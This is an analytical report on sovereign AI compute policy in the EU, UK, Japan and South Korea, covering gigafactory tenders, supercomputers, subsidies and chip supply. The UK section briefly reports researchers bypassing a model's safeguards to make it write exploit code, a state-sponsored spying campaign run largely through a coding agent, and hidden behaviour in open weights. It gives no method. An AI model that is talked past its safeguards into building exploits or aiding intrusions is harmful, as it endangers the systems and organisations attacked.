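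The tender makes an exception for large customers. A hyperscaler may rent part of a gigafactory and run its own services there without meeting the general conditions on sovereignty and data location, though public overseers can still screen its users. The exception exists because the builders need customers who can sign contracts worth billions, and Europe has few. But a gigafactory with Microsoft as its main tenant would do less for European independence than its ownership suggests.

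The builders will almost certainly buy American chips. They may only use hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", which effectively excludes Huawei. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. Under the tender, operators are expected to have European-controlled software working within four years of opening, while proposals for European chips are only encouraged.

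### How the EU chooses sites, and why it took so long

Consortia propose the sites, and EuroHPC JU's governing board ranks the bids with the help of independent experts. National governments have no role in the evaluation, but they influence where sites are built because each site needs financial support from its host country. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as participants for the medium sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for the large ones. France, which has the biggest private projects in the EU, has put itself forward for a medium site and promised to order €100 million of computing time from it, equal to 0.2% of the price of the Fouju campus.

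The programme began in February 2025 as InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, which were not formal bids. They covered 60 sites in 16 member states, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Reports ‘Very High Momentum and Interest’ in AI Infrastructure*, and the Commission planned to open the formal competition before the end of the year.

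In the same month, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, by December it was running an estimated 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. The seven gigafactories together need only 220,000 when they open.

Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that the Commission had postponed its gigafactory call to early 2026. EuroHPC JU could not support gigafactories without a change to its founding regulation, and member states approved that change only on 9 December 2025. The amended regulation required governments to promise their share of the money before the call opened. They also had to sign a joint purchasing agreement.

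Several governments had hoped to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) warned in March that they would have to commit this money by June 2026 and pay it out by August, far too soon for such complicated projects. EuroHPC JU opened the call on 30 July, after the June deadline had passed.

Bids were originally due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Having no bids three weeks before the deadline is not very alarming, since bidders for large contracts tend to submit late. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. It kept the December deadline for the large sites.

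The first gigafactories could open around the middle of 2028 if EuroHPC JU chooses winners in early 2027 as planned. Winners have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to open. The builders at Abilene broke ground in mid-2024 and took about 18 months to reach 100,000 GPUs, so the EU's deadline is not slow. Europe's delay came earlier, in the two years between announcing the programme and choosing the winners.

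### The 15% target

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a report that proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026) treats this as the Commission's plan, but *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (The News International, 2026) describes the report as a non-binding roadmap. Snabe also wants Europe to concentrate on AI in sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

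In September, a group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already asked for the same 15% by the same year, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI compute. All countries other than the United States and China have about 18% combined, so Europe is aiming for nearly as much as that whole group has today.

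Europe 2031 shows how hard this would be. In its default forecast, European AI compute grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Europe's share of the world total rises from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to just above 5% because the rest of the world is building too. These figures include Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU alone would have less.

The forecast's starting share for Europe, 5% of world capacity, looks too high. The forecast puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would mean 66 gigawatts by December. Europe's 2 gigawatts would then be 3% of the total. Europe 2031 acknowledges that the forecast's list of European sites may be incomplete, but if it is complete, Europe has further to go than the forecast suggests.

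Europe 2031 expects a world total of around 370 gigawatts in 2031. Fifteen per cent of this is about 56 gigawatts, or 35 more than Europe would have by default. At Fouju's price per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about €1.2 trillion, roughly twice what the biggest American technology companies are spending on AI compute this year. The seven gigafactories would supply less than 1 gigawatt of the extra capacity. Snabe's deadline is a year earlier, when the world total should be somewhat smaller, but Europe would have less time to build.

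Chip supply may be a tighter limit than money. Europe 2031 assumes that chip factories worldwide are already running near capacity, so every chip that goes to Europe is one that another region doesn't get. In its more ambitious scenario, Europe does reach 15% by 2031, with about nine percentage points coming from the United States. Much of this shift happens because American companies choose to build in Europe. The easiest way for the EU to meet a target for compute located in Europe is therefore to invite in the companies it wants to depend on less.

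Europe is very unlikely to reach the target of 15% by 2030, because even keeping its 5% share would require it to multiply its capacity by ten. The target could still be useful if it pushed governments to speed up permits and grid connections.

### One big site or seven

Few European governments would spend several billion euros on an AI cluster on their own, and most of their countries have no AI company that could use all its capacity. Together they can promise builders more business and put the chips where there is power, such as hydroelectric in the Nordic countries, nuclear in France or solar in Spain and Portugal. Using several sites also gives some protection against a local power failure.

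*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that a consortium of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plans a single gigafactory spread across four sites: Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a fourth in Sweden. Nokia would supply the network connecting the sites.

The objection is that training a frontier model requires many chips in one place, and the EU is dividing its money among at least seven sites. A single site with all 930 megawatts would rival Colossus 2 as it stands today, but the largest guaranteed site will have 150 megawatts, less than Abilene had in December 2025.

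The tender limits this problem without removing it. At least one site in every multi-country project must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, so a consortium can't qualify by combining a dozen small clusters. But the EU divides its payments among a project's sites in proportion to their computing capacity. If a large project opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another, the small site gets a fifth of the EU's payments. EuroHPC JU's guidance for governments adds to the incentive to spread projects across countries, because a host country has to support only the site on its own territory. Every finance minister can therefore insist on a site in their own country in return for funding.

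Finding a gigawatt of power for a single site would probably have taken longer than finding 150 megawatts in each of seven places, and it isn't obvious who would use it. Mistral is the natural candidate, but Germany and Italy would then be paying for a French company's training runs. Hospitals, ministries and small companies will mostly need inference, which can be spread across several sites without harm, so the gigafactories suit them well. But the gigafactories are too small for frontier training, which the Commission gives as one of the main reasons for building them.

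### Mistral, ASML and a dispute with Washington

Mistral's data centres would probably keep running for some years in a dispute with the United States, because a French company operates them and has its own models. The gigafactories should be about as resilient, except for any part that a hyperscaler runs. Nothing in their design protects Europe against a halt in chip deliveries, and the second phase depends entirely on chips that nobody has bought yet.

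Mistral also puts France ahead of India in training, because it can train a good model, though not a frontier one, on machines it controls. The fastest way to narrow the gap with the frontier would be to give Mistral most of a gigawatt campus such as Fouju for its own use, but its partners from Abu Dhabi and California may not want that.

The United States and China both need technology from ASML, a European company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports to China, largely at Washington's request. Cutting off TSMC or Intel would be much more dangerous. The machines contain important American parts, so the United States could retaliate against ASML directly, and Europe buys its own AI chips from the factories that would suffer. Threatening a cutoff might still help European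 buyers negotiate for scarce chips. The 15% scenario in Europe 2031 relies on this kind of bargaining.

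## The United Kingdom: public supercomputers and foreign frontier models

The British government pays for public supercomputers outright, whereas the European Union plans to buy time on sites that private investors will build. Universities run the British machines for researchers and start-ups. This gives Britain firm control over some hardware, but the best AI models belong to American companies that don't release the weights, so Britain can't run those models on its own machines even if it buys more of them.

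### Twenty-one exaFLOPS

Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026). Capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year of the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Nearly all the growth came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol opened in July 2025.

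A rating in exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations a second) depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100. They reach 21 exaFLOPS only in 8-bit arithmetic and with a shortcut that skips zeros, which doubles the rated speed. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic without the shortcut, they reach about 5.4 exaFLOPS.

The government's compute roadmap of July 2025 sets a goal of 420 exaFLOPS by 2030. On the same generous measure, that is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of what the EU's seven gigafactories must have when they open. That capacity would have been 0.7% of the world's AI compute in January 2026 and will be a much smaller share by 2030.

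Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 190 times as much power for computing. A developer with all of Isambard-AI for six months could do about a third more training than Sarvam could with its Indian allocation, which would be enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4.

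The next big machine is a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, planned for 2030. It is the largest item in a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan described in June in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026). The government had cancelled an £800 million predecessor in 2024 and then changed its mind. At the price Mistral paid for its GPUs this year, £750 million would buy about 40,000 H100-equivalents if none of the money went on the building. Chips will be better value by 2030, but other buyers will benefit from that too.

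### The Sovereign AI Unit

The government set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, and in April 2026 the unit began investing £500 million in British companies. The UK Sovereign AI Fund makes investments of £1–10 million, much like a venture capital firm, but it also offers start-ups up to a million GPU hours. That is about a week's use of the whole of Isambard-AI, compared with the roughly 18 million hours that Sarvam received from India's programme.

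Some of the money goes to chip designers. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced a stake in Fractile, a company in Bristol and London. If Fractile succeeds, Britain will have a supplier that the US government doesn't directly control, though American export rules would still cover any chips that TSMC made for it.

A separate £180 million scheme buys research from British firms and lets them keep the intellectual property, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*. The first two contracts, awarded in December 2026, were worth £5.1 million in total. Arondite won the larger one, for AI that works in difficult frontline conditions. Doubleword got £2 million to make models cheaper to run on British infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First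 Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026).

### A national model

Cosine, a London start-up, is using Isambard-AI to train Lumen Sovereign, which it describes as Britain's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems and several other large companies have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it. These memoranda don't oblige the companies to buy anything. Vodafone joined in July. Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* adds that the model will be able to run on networks with no internet connection, which matters to defence customers.

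This appears to be the open-weight national model that Woodward and Rogoyski expected in late 2026. Cosine does not seem to have released it by early December, and there are no test results. It is almost certainly wrong to call the model "frontier", given the size of the machine. A less capable model could still be very useful to a bank or a ministry, particularly if Cosine trains it well on the kinds of work they do.

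### The American projects

The largest clusters planned for Britain are private. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in the country by 2028, half of it on buildings and equipment. Its plans included a site at Loughton, near London, where the British operator Nscale would install more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI announced Stargate UK, also with Nscale, but said only that it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000. In June 2026 the chip designer AMD and the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius added commitments worth nearly £4 billion, according to Blackman.

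Even OpenAI's first 8,000 GPUs would exceed Isambard-AI's capacity, so a few such sites would largely determine how much AI compute Britain has on its soil. They would do little for its access to models, because a closed model running in Loughton would still belong to its American developer, which could withdraw it there as easily as in Virginia.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to selected partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

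Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

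The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. In its own tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicted three of its own published opinions. One of the two legal provisions it relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to civilian users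 in the UK, such as hospitals.

Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington said there was "zero chance" of one. Britain received no special treatment even though its government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The practical damage was probably small, since customers had had access for only three days and could go back to what they were using before. Americans had also lost access. Mythos 5 is more worrying for an ally, because a group of American organisations regained access from 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners on 30 June.

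Two later episodes suggest that June was not a one-off. On the day the first Mythos users returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and said it had shared their names with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 of these companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI planned a broad release within weeks, so this was a delay, and it applied to most Americans too. In October, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Expertise in testing models is one of Britain's real strengths, but Britain needs American permission to use it on these models.

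### What a dependent state can secure

Woodward and Rogoyski base their argument on the June order. Attackers already use AI agents. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Defenders will increasingly need comparable models, and a foreign government can cut off access to them within days. The paper argues that almost no country can solve this problem by building its own.

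Frontier training costs far more than Britain plans to spend on hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski put a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3–5 billion and a gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that price per gigawatt, Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan would buy about 36 megawatts. The cost of a frontier training run has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, drew a different lesson from June, that Britain can't rely on its allies and must do more to build a full set of technologies at home. That may be right for chips or software in which British firms are strong, but not for frontier training, given these costs.

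Four things remain within reach, at Woodward and Rogoyski's rough prices:

- domestic clusters that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars
- legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems, which costs little
- models adapted to national languages and needs, for under $10 million each
- people who can test and operate models, for tens of millions a year

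A country can also train a model as capable as last year's fairly cheaply, because the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. An older model is good enough for sorting through security logs or deciding which software to patch first, but it offers less reassurance against an attacker with a newer one.

The paper recommends that allies use diplomacy to secure access to frontier models. They would ask for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions, much as they do for energy supplies. The value of such a promise is doubtful. The paper's own example is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it, and Europe still spent billions on its own system, Galileo. An agreement would make a cut-off slower and more embarrassing for Washington, but a president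 could still order one by citing national security.

### Chinese models on British chips

A British ministry could keep an open-weight model on its own disks and run it on chips in Bristol, instead of relying only on a promise of continued access to foreign models. If that access were cut off, the ministry would still have a model, though a somewhat worse one.

How much worse depends on the task. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart compared Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3 with the leading closed models on hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

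| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code of its choice on the target (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average, for the best |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7, for the best |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a paying customer would have got worse results than they did. The first row comes from a single benchmark, and developers have since released stronger open and closed models. Hacking is also an unusually hard test for open models. The gap is smaller on everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine software, and a ministry might hardly notice the switch.

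Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. Isambard-AI could in principle hold about 85 copies. If each handled 300 requests at a time, together they could handle about 25,000, which is plenty for central government but far too few for the whole country. Running them would also leave no room on the machine for researchers. A dedicated cluster of 100 copies would need 6,400 H100s, or $160 million of chips at list price, which fits the paper's estimate. This would be the most useful way to spend public compute money in Britain to guard against another June, and it would cost less than a quarter as much as the Edinburgh supercomputer.

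The best open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on them makes Britain dependent on China. They create less dependence than renting a model from a Chinese company would, because Moonshot can't recall weights that are already in Bristol. But if the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing new models, Britain's fallback would drop further behind the frontier every month. Buyers also can't easily tell how a developer trained a model or whether the developer hid unwanted behaviour in it, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

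The United States could also obstruct a switch to open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral publicly defended open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying the other way that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt such restrictions, it would control Britain's access to both the closed models and their replacement. The paper therefore advises governments to keep lawfully obtained weights on their own disks and regularly practise switching to them. A British ministry could also hold a Mistral model, which is weaker than the best Chinese ones but much easier to defend politically.

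### British leverage

Isambard-AI would keep running for years in a dispute with the United States, since a British university operates it. The American-run sites might not.

Britain has little leverage. Arm, in Cambridge, designs the processor cores that Nvidia puts beside many of its GPUs, including those in Isambard-AI. But Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, and Nvidia already has licences for Arm's designs. Google DeepMind employs many of the world's best AI researchers in London, but it works for its American parent. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, and its diplomats secured nothing in June.

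## Japan and South Korea: national programmes in chip-supplying countries

Japan and South Korea have more to bargain with than Britain. Like Britain, they import finished AI chips from American companies, but those companies could not make the chips without Japanese materials and equipment or Korean memory. Both countries also have large domestic cloud and telecoms companies that their governments can pay to build clusters.

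### Japan's cloud subsidies

Japan subsidises AI compute under the Economic Security Promotion Act, a 2022 law meant to protect the country from shortages of essential goods. The government designates critical products, including chips, batteries and cloud software. Companies submit plans for supplying them, and if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approves a plan, the state agency NEDO pays part of the cost.

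In its policy for cloud programmes, revised in February 2024, METI noted that companies based in Japan had only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services and that their share was falling. The ministry feared that a foreign provider could stop its service and halt its Japanese customers' business, or that someone could access those customers' data where Japan had no direct control.

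METI's notes for applicants list the conditions for AI clusters. A company had to offer at least 0.75 exaFLOPS by September 2025, or at least 7.5 exaFLOPS by March 2028 if it started later. METI counts 16-bit operations without the shortcut of skipping zeros, so one exaFLOPS takes about 1,000 H100s. The company also had to plan for at least 100 customers, manage the service from Japan, charge less than the market price and keep the machines in service for at least three years.

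The state pays up to half the cost for universities and smaller companies and up to a third for large ones. It caps eligible costs at 7.7 billion yen per exaFLOPS, or about $47,000 per H100 at 161 yen to the dollar. A smaller company could therefore get nearly $24,000 per H100, roughly the list price of the chip without its server.

METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024) lists the first five winners of that year's round. Arab News reported the amount for SoftBank, which METI approved in May.

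| Applicant | Maximum subsidy |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 billion yen ($311 million) |
| SoftBank | 42.1 billion yen ($261 million) |
| KDDI | 10.2 billion yen ($64 million) |
| Highreso | 7.7 billion yen ($48 million) |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.6 billion yen ($16 million) |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.9 billion yen ($12 million) |

The total is about 115 billion yen ($710 million), and two companies get 80% of it. One of them, Sakura Internet, is a surprising recipient because it is a web-hosting company from Osaka with less than a tenth of SoftBank's staff.

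The Act deals with emergencies but requires little of these companies during one. If supply breaks down, they must try to expand their capacity as far as their business situation allows. A company whose machines were all in use and which could not import more chips could do almost nothing. However, METI can cancel its approval of a company that fails to carry out its plan, and NEDO can then ask the company to return money.

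### What the subsidies have built

In *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025), a talk to cloud companies, METI official Akimoto Yuta reported that subsidised companies had installed 9.8 exaFLOPS by March 2025 and expected to reach 60 by March 2028. That would be about 60,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the EU requires a medium gigafactory to have after expansion.

SoftBank has grown fastest. It started in September 2023 with about 2,000 older Nvidia GPUs and added about 4,000 of the H100's generation a year later (SoftBank, 2024). By July 2025 it had over 10,000 GPUs and 13.7 exaFLOPS, more than half its goal of 25.7 exaFLOPS. The first user of the newest part was SB Intuitions, SoftBank's own subsidiary for Japanese language models (SoftBank, 2025). METI had said it would favour plans that also served developers outside the applicant's group. In May 2026 SoftBank announced a commercial GPU cloud for October,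 with a trial version available immediately (SoftBank, 2026).

Sakura sells more directly to outsiders. Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet GPU cloud selected for Sakana AI's Geniac AI model project* reports that Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, chose Sakura's GPUs for a state-backed model project this year. In March, Japan's Digital Agency also chose Sakura as a supplier of the "government cloud", which central and local governments share. Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider* (2026) reports that Sakura is the first Japanese supplier, alongside four American ones. If an American provider had to cut off a Japanese ministry, the ministry could now move to an approved domestic one, though moving could take months and Sakura might not have the capacity.

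American companies are investing far more. In 2024 Amazon's cloud division promised to invest 2.26 trillion yen by 2027, about twenty times METI's entire 2024 subsidy round, while Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years and Oracle $8 billion over ten. Much of this pays for ordinary cloud services, so the gap in AI compute is probably smaller. The subsidies are still unlikely to raise the Japanese share of the market much above 30%, but they could keep a few domestic operators in business. METI had said it feared that domestic operators would withdraw altogether.

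### ABCI and FugakuNEXT

Since 2018, Japan has had a public AI supercomputer, ABCI, which belongs to the national research institute AIST. In 2024, 杉之尾 of METI told cloud companies that ABCI had 0.8 exaFLOPS for about 3,000 users, or roughly a quarter of an H100 each. The developers of the best models had apparently used more than ten times the computing power of the whole machine.

AIST replaced it in January 2025 with ABCI 3.0, which has 6,128 Nvidia H200s and reaches about 6.2 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. ABCI 3.0 is slightly larger than Britain's Isambard-AI and has much the same uses and limits.

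The research institute RIKEN is developing FugakuNEXT, due around 2030, with Fujitsu and Nvidia. The target is over 600 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic with zero-skipping, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, compared with the 106,000 that Britain plans for its whole public system by the same year. The machine will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs. Its predecessor, Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, ran entirely on Fujitsu-designed processors, so Japan's new flagship will depend more on an American supplier than Fugaku did. RIKEN had a good reason to accept this, because Fugaku's processors are slow at AI work.

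### A Japanese model for robots

METI also subsidises the compute that model developers use, through its GENIAC programme. According to Akimoto's figures, the first three rounds, from February 2024 to February 2026, included 53 projects. METI covered half the cost for large companies and more for small ones. In the first round, it paid only for compute on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. It used these foreign clouds despite wanting to protect Japan from them, presumably because domestic companies did not yet have enough suitable chips. Later rounds let developers choose any provider.

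According to Akimoto, one early project trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. That is a good result for a small programme, although GPT-4o was a general model and a Japanese developer should do best on Japanese tests. GENIAC has since turned to specialised models. In September 2026, SB Intuitions won support for a model that controls two-armed factory robots. It will train the model on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data (SB Intuitions, 2026).

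In June 2026 METI made a much larger grant of 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) for a single Japanese model to control robots, according to *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years if development goes well, almost nine times the 2024 cloud round.

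The money goes to Noetra, a company led by Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) sets out the schedule. Noetra will start on clusters that Japanese companies already run. It plans to build a reasoning model first, then a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and one that can interpret physical space by fiscal 2030. In April 2027 it will begin building its own cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, which should open in June 2028. Tu (2026) reported in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn is a likely infrastructure partner.

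A Rubin GPU is about nine times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so Noetra's cluster would be equivalent to around 240,000 H100s. This is the most serious training cluster in any national programme described so far, because one developer will control all of it. It is about the size OpenAI's Abilene site had reached by December 2025, two and a half years earlier.

Robots are a sensible choice because Japan is one of the largest makers of industrial robots, and its factories have data on physical work that American developers can't collect from the internet. Noetra could produce something that Honda or Sony would want to use even if it failed to match the best language models. But its first large cluster depends on Nvidia delivering 27,500 chips on time.

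### South Korea's 260,000 GPUs

Nvidia promised South Korea nearly ten times as many GPUs, 260,000, in October 2025, during a visit by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" that number. Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, reports that 60,000 are for Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, and 50,000 each are for Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government. If Nvidia delivered all 260,000 as Blackwell chips, they would equal about 650,000 H100s, three times the opening capacity of all seven EU gigafactories.

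The South Korean government plans to buy 35,000 of its 50,000 GPUs directly and get the other 15,000 through a new National AI Computing Center. In November 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government had "secured" computing capacity equal to about 21,000 Nvidia B200s and expected the rest by early 2027.

Far fewer had arrived. The same month, a vice minister said that 10,000 GPUs were in the country and in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). A 2025 budget paid for these, and the ministry had already chosen the cloud companies that would install them when Huang visited. The ministry now seems to count them towards his promise.

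Most of the rest of the 21,000 must come from a second purchase, which 최 (2026) reported in June in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The state will spend about 2 trillion won (roughly $1.5 billion) on some 10,000 GPUs, including Rubins, and Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and a smaller company called Elice will run them. That is about $150,000 per GPU, two and a half times what Mistral paid, but Rubins are much faster than Mistral's chips and the budget also covers installation and operation.

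Progress on the companies' 210,000 GPUs is harder to judge from outside. The clearest sign is that Nvidia paid 1.34 trillion won on 6 November for a 4.13% stake in Naver as part of a joint data centre business.

Only 51.8% of the South Korean government's first 10,104 GPUs were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The vice minister may have meant that the government had assigned all of them to 215 projects. The usage rate is better than the 22% in India's scheme but poor for chips that lose value every month, and the government is about to receive many more.

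South Korean buyers don't need an American export licence, so in practice Nvidia sets the schedule. When Jensen Huang resigned in November, the government had to ask Nvidia whether the hardware plans of the state and four of Korea's largest businesses still held. Ministry officials met the company the next day, and it confirmed the plans. A day after that meeting Elon Musk, a major customer, wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, so it is unclear whether those informal deals would have held without him.

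### The computing centre and the model contest

In 2025 the government twice invited bids to build the National AI Computing Center with public and private money, and received none. It had demanded a 51% public stake, the right to make the private partners buy that stake back, and a growing share of Korean chips. After it cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the other two demands, a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid in October 2025. The centre, at Haenam in the south-west, is due to have 15,000 GPUs by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, so Bae's date of early 2027 probably applies only to the chips that the state buys directly.

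South Korea's government runs a contest to decide which developers get much of the public compute for large models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and the games company NC. It aimed for models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's best, and planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left.

In January 2026 the South Korean government eliminated Naver and NC from the contest. Naver, the best-known contestant, was eliminated because part of its model used trained parameters from Qwen, the open-weight model family of China's Alibaba. Reusing parameters is common and saves developers a lot of money, but the rules required contestants to train everything themselves. The government then let another start-up, Motif Technologies, join the three remaining teams.

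The rule makes sense as a way to ensure that Korea has people who can build a model from scratch, which the government has decided to pay for. It makes less sense as a way to get ministries a cheap model, since an adapted Chinese model would probably do better on most tasks.

LG's model, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters and ranked among the ten best open-weight models on one independent index at release. LG built it with modest resources. The state planned to lend each team that needed chips up to about 1,000 B200s. Over six months, that many chips could do around 60% as much training as the Indian start-up Sarvam's allocation. Reaching 95% of frontier performance with that much compute is close to impossible unless the government chooses very easy tests.

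### Korean AI chips

South Korea also has two start-ups whose AI chips are in use by customers. FuriosaAI designs the RNGD chip for running trained models. LG AI Research adopted it in July 2025 after seven months of testing, and reported 2.25 times as much work per watt as it got from GPUs. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced chips in January 2026. Each does about a quarter as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the batch equals roughly 1,000 H100s, compared with the 650,000 in Nvidia's promise.

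SK Telecom owns shares in Rebellions, a rival of FuriosaAI, and has run phone services such as call summaries on Rebellions' chips. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's chip in Taiwan, but Samsung makes Rebellions' newest chip in Korea and supplies its memory. South Korea is one of the few countries besides the United States and China that could design an AI chip, manufacture it and make its memory at home. American law still covers the Rebellions chip because Samsung's factories use American machines.

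Neither company makes chips that could realistically replace Nvidia's in large-scale training. Their chips could be a fallback for inference, and the government could help the companies most by buying more of them. Instead, it dropped the requirement that the computing centre use Korean chips. Bae's list of joint projects with Nvidia does include connecting Korean chips to Nvidia's systems through NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. That would make the Korean chips easier to sell, but only to customers who already have Nvidia's equipment.

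### Did South Korea have a major cluster?

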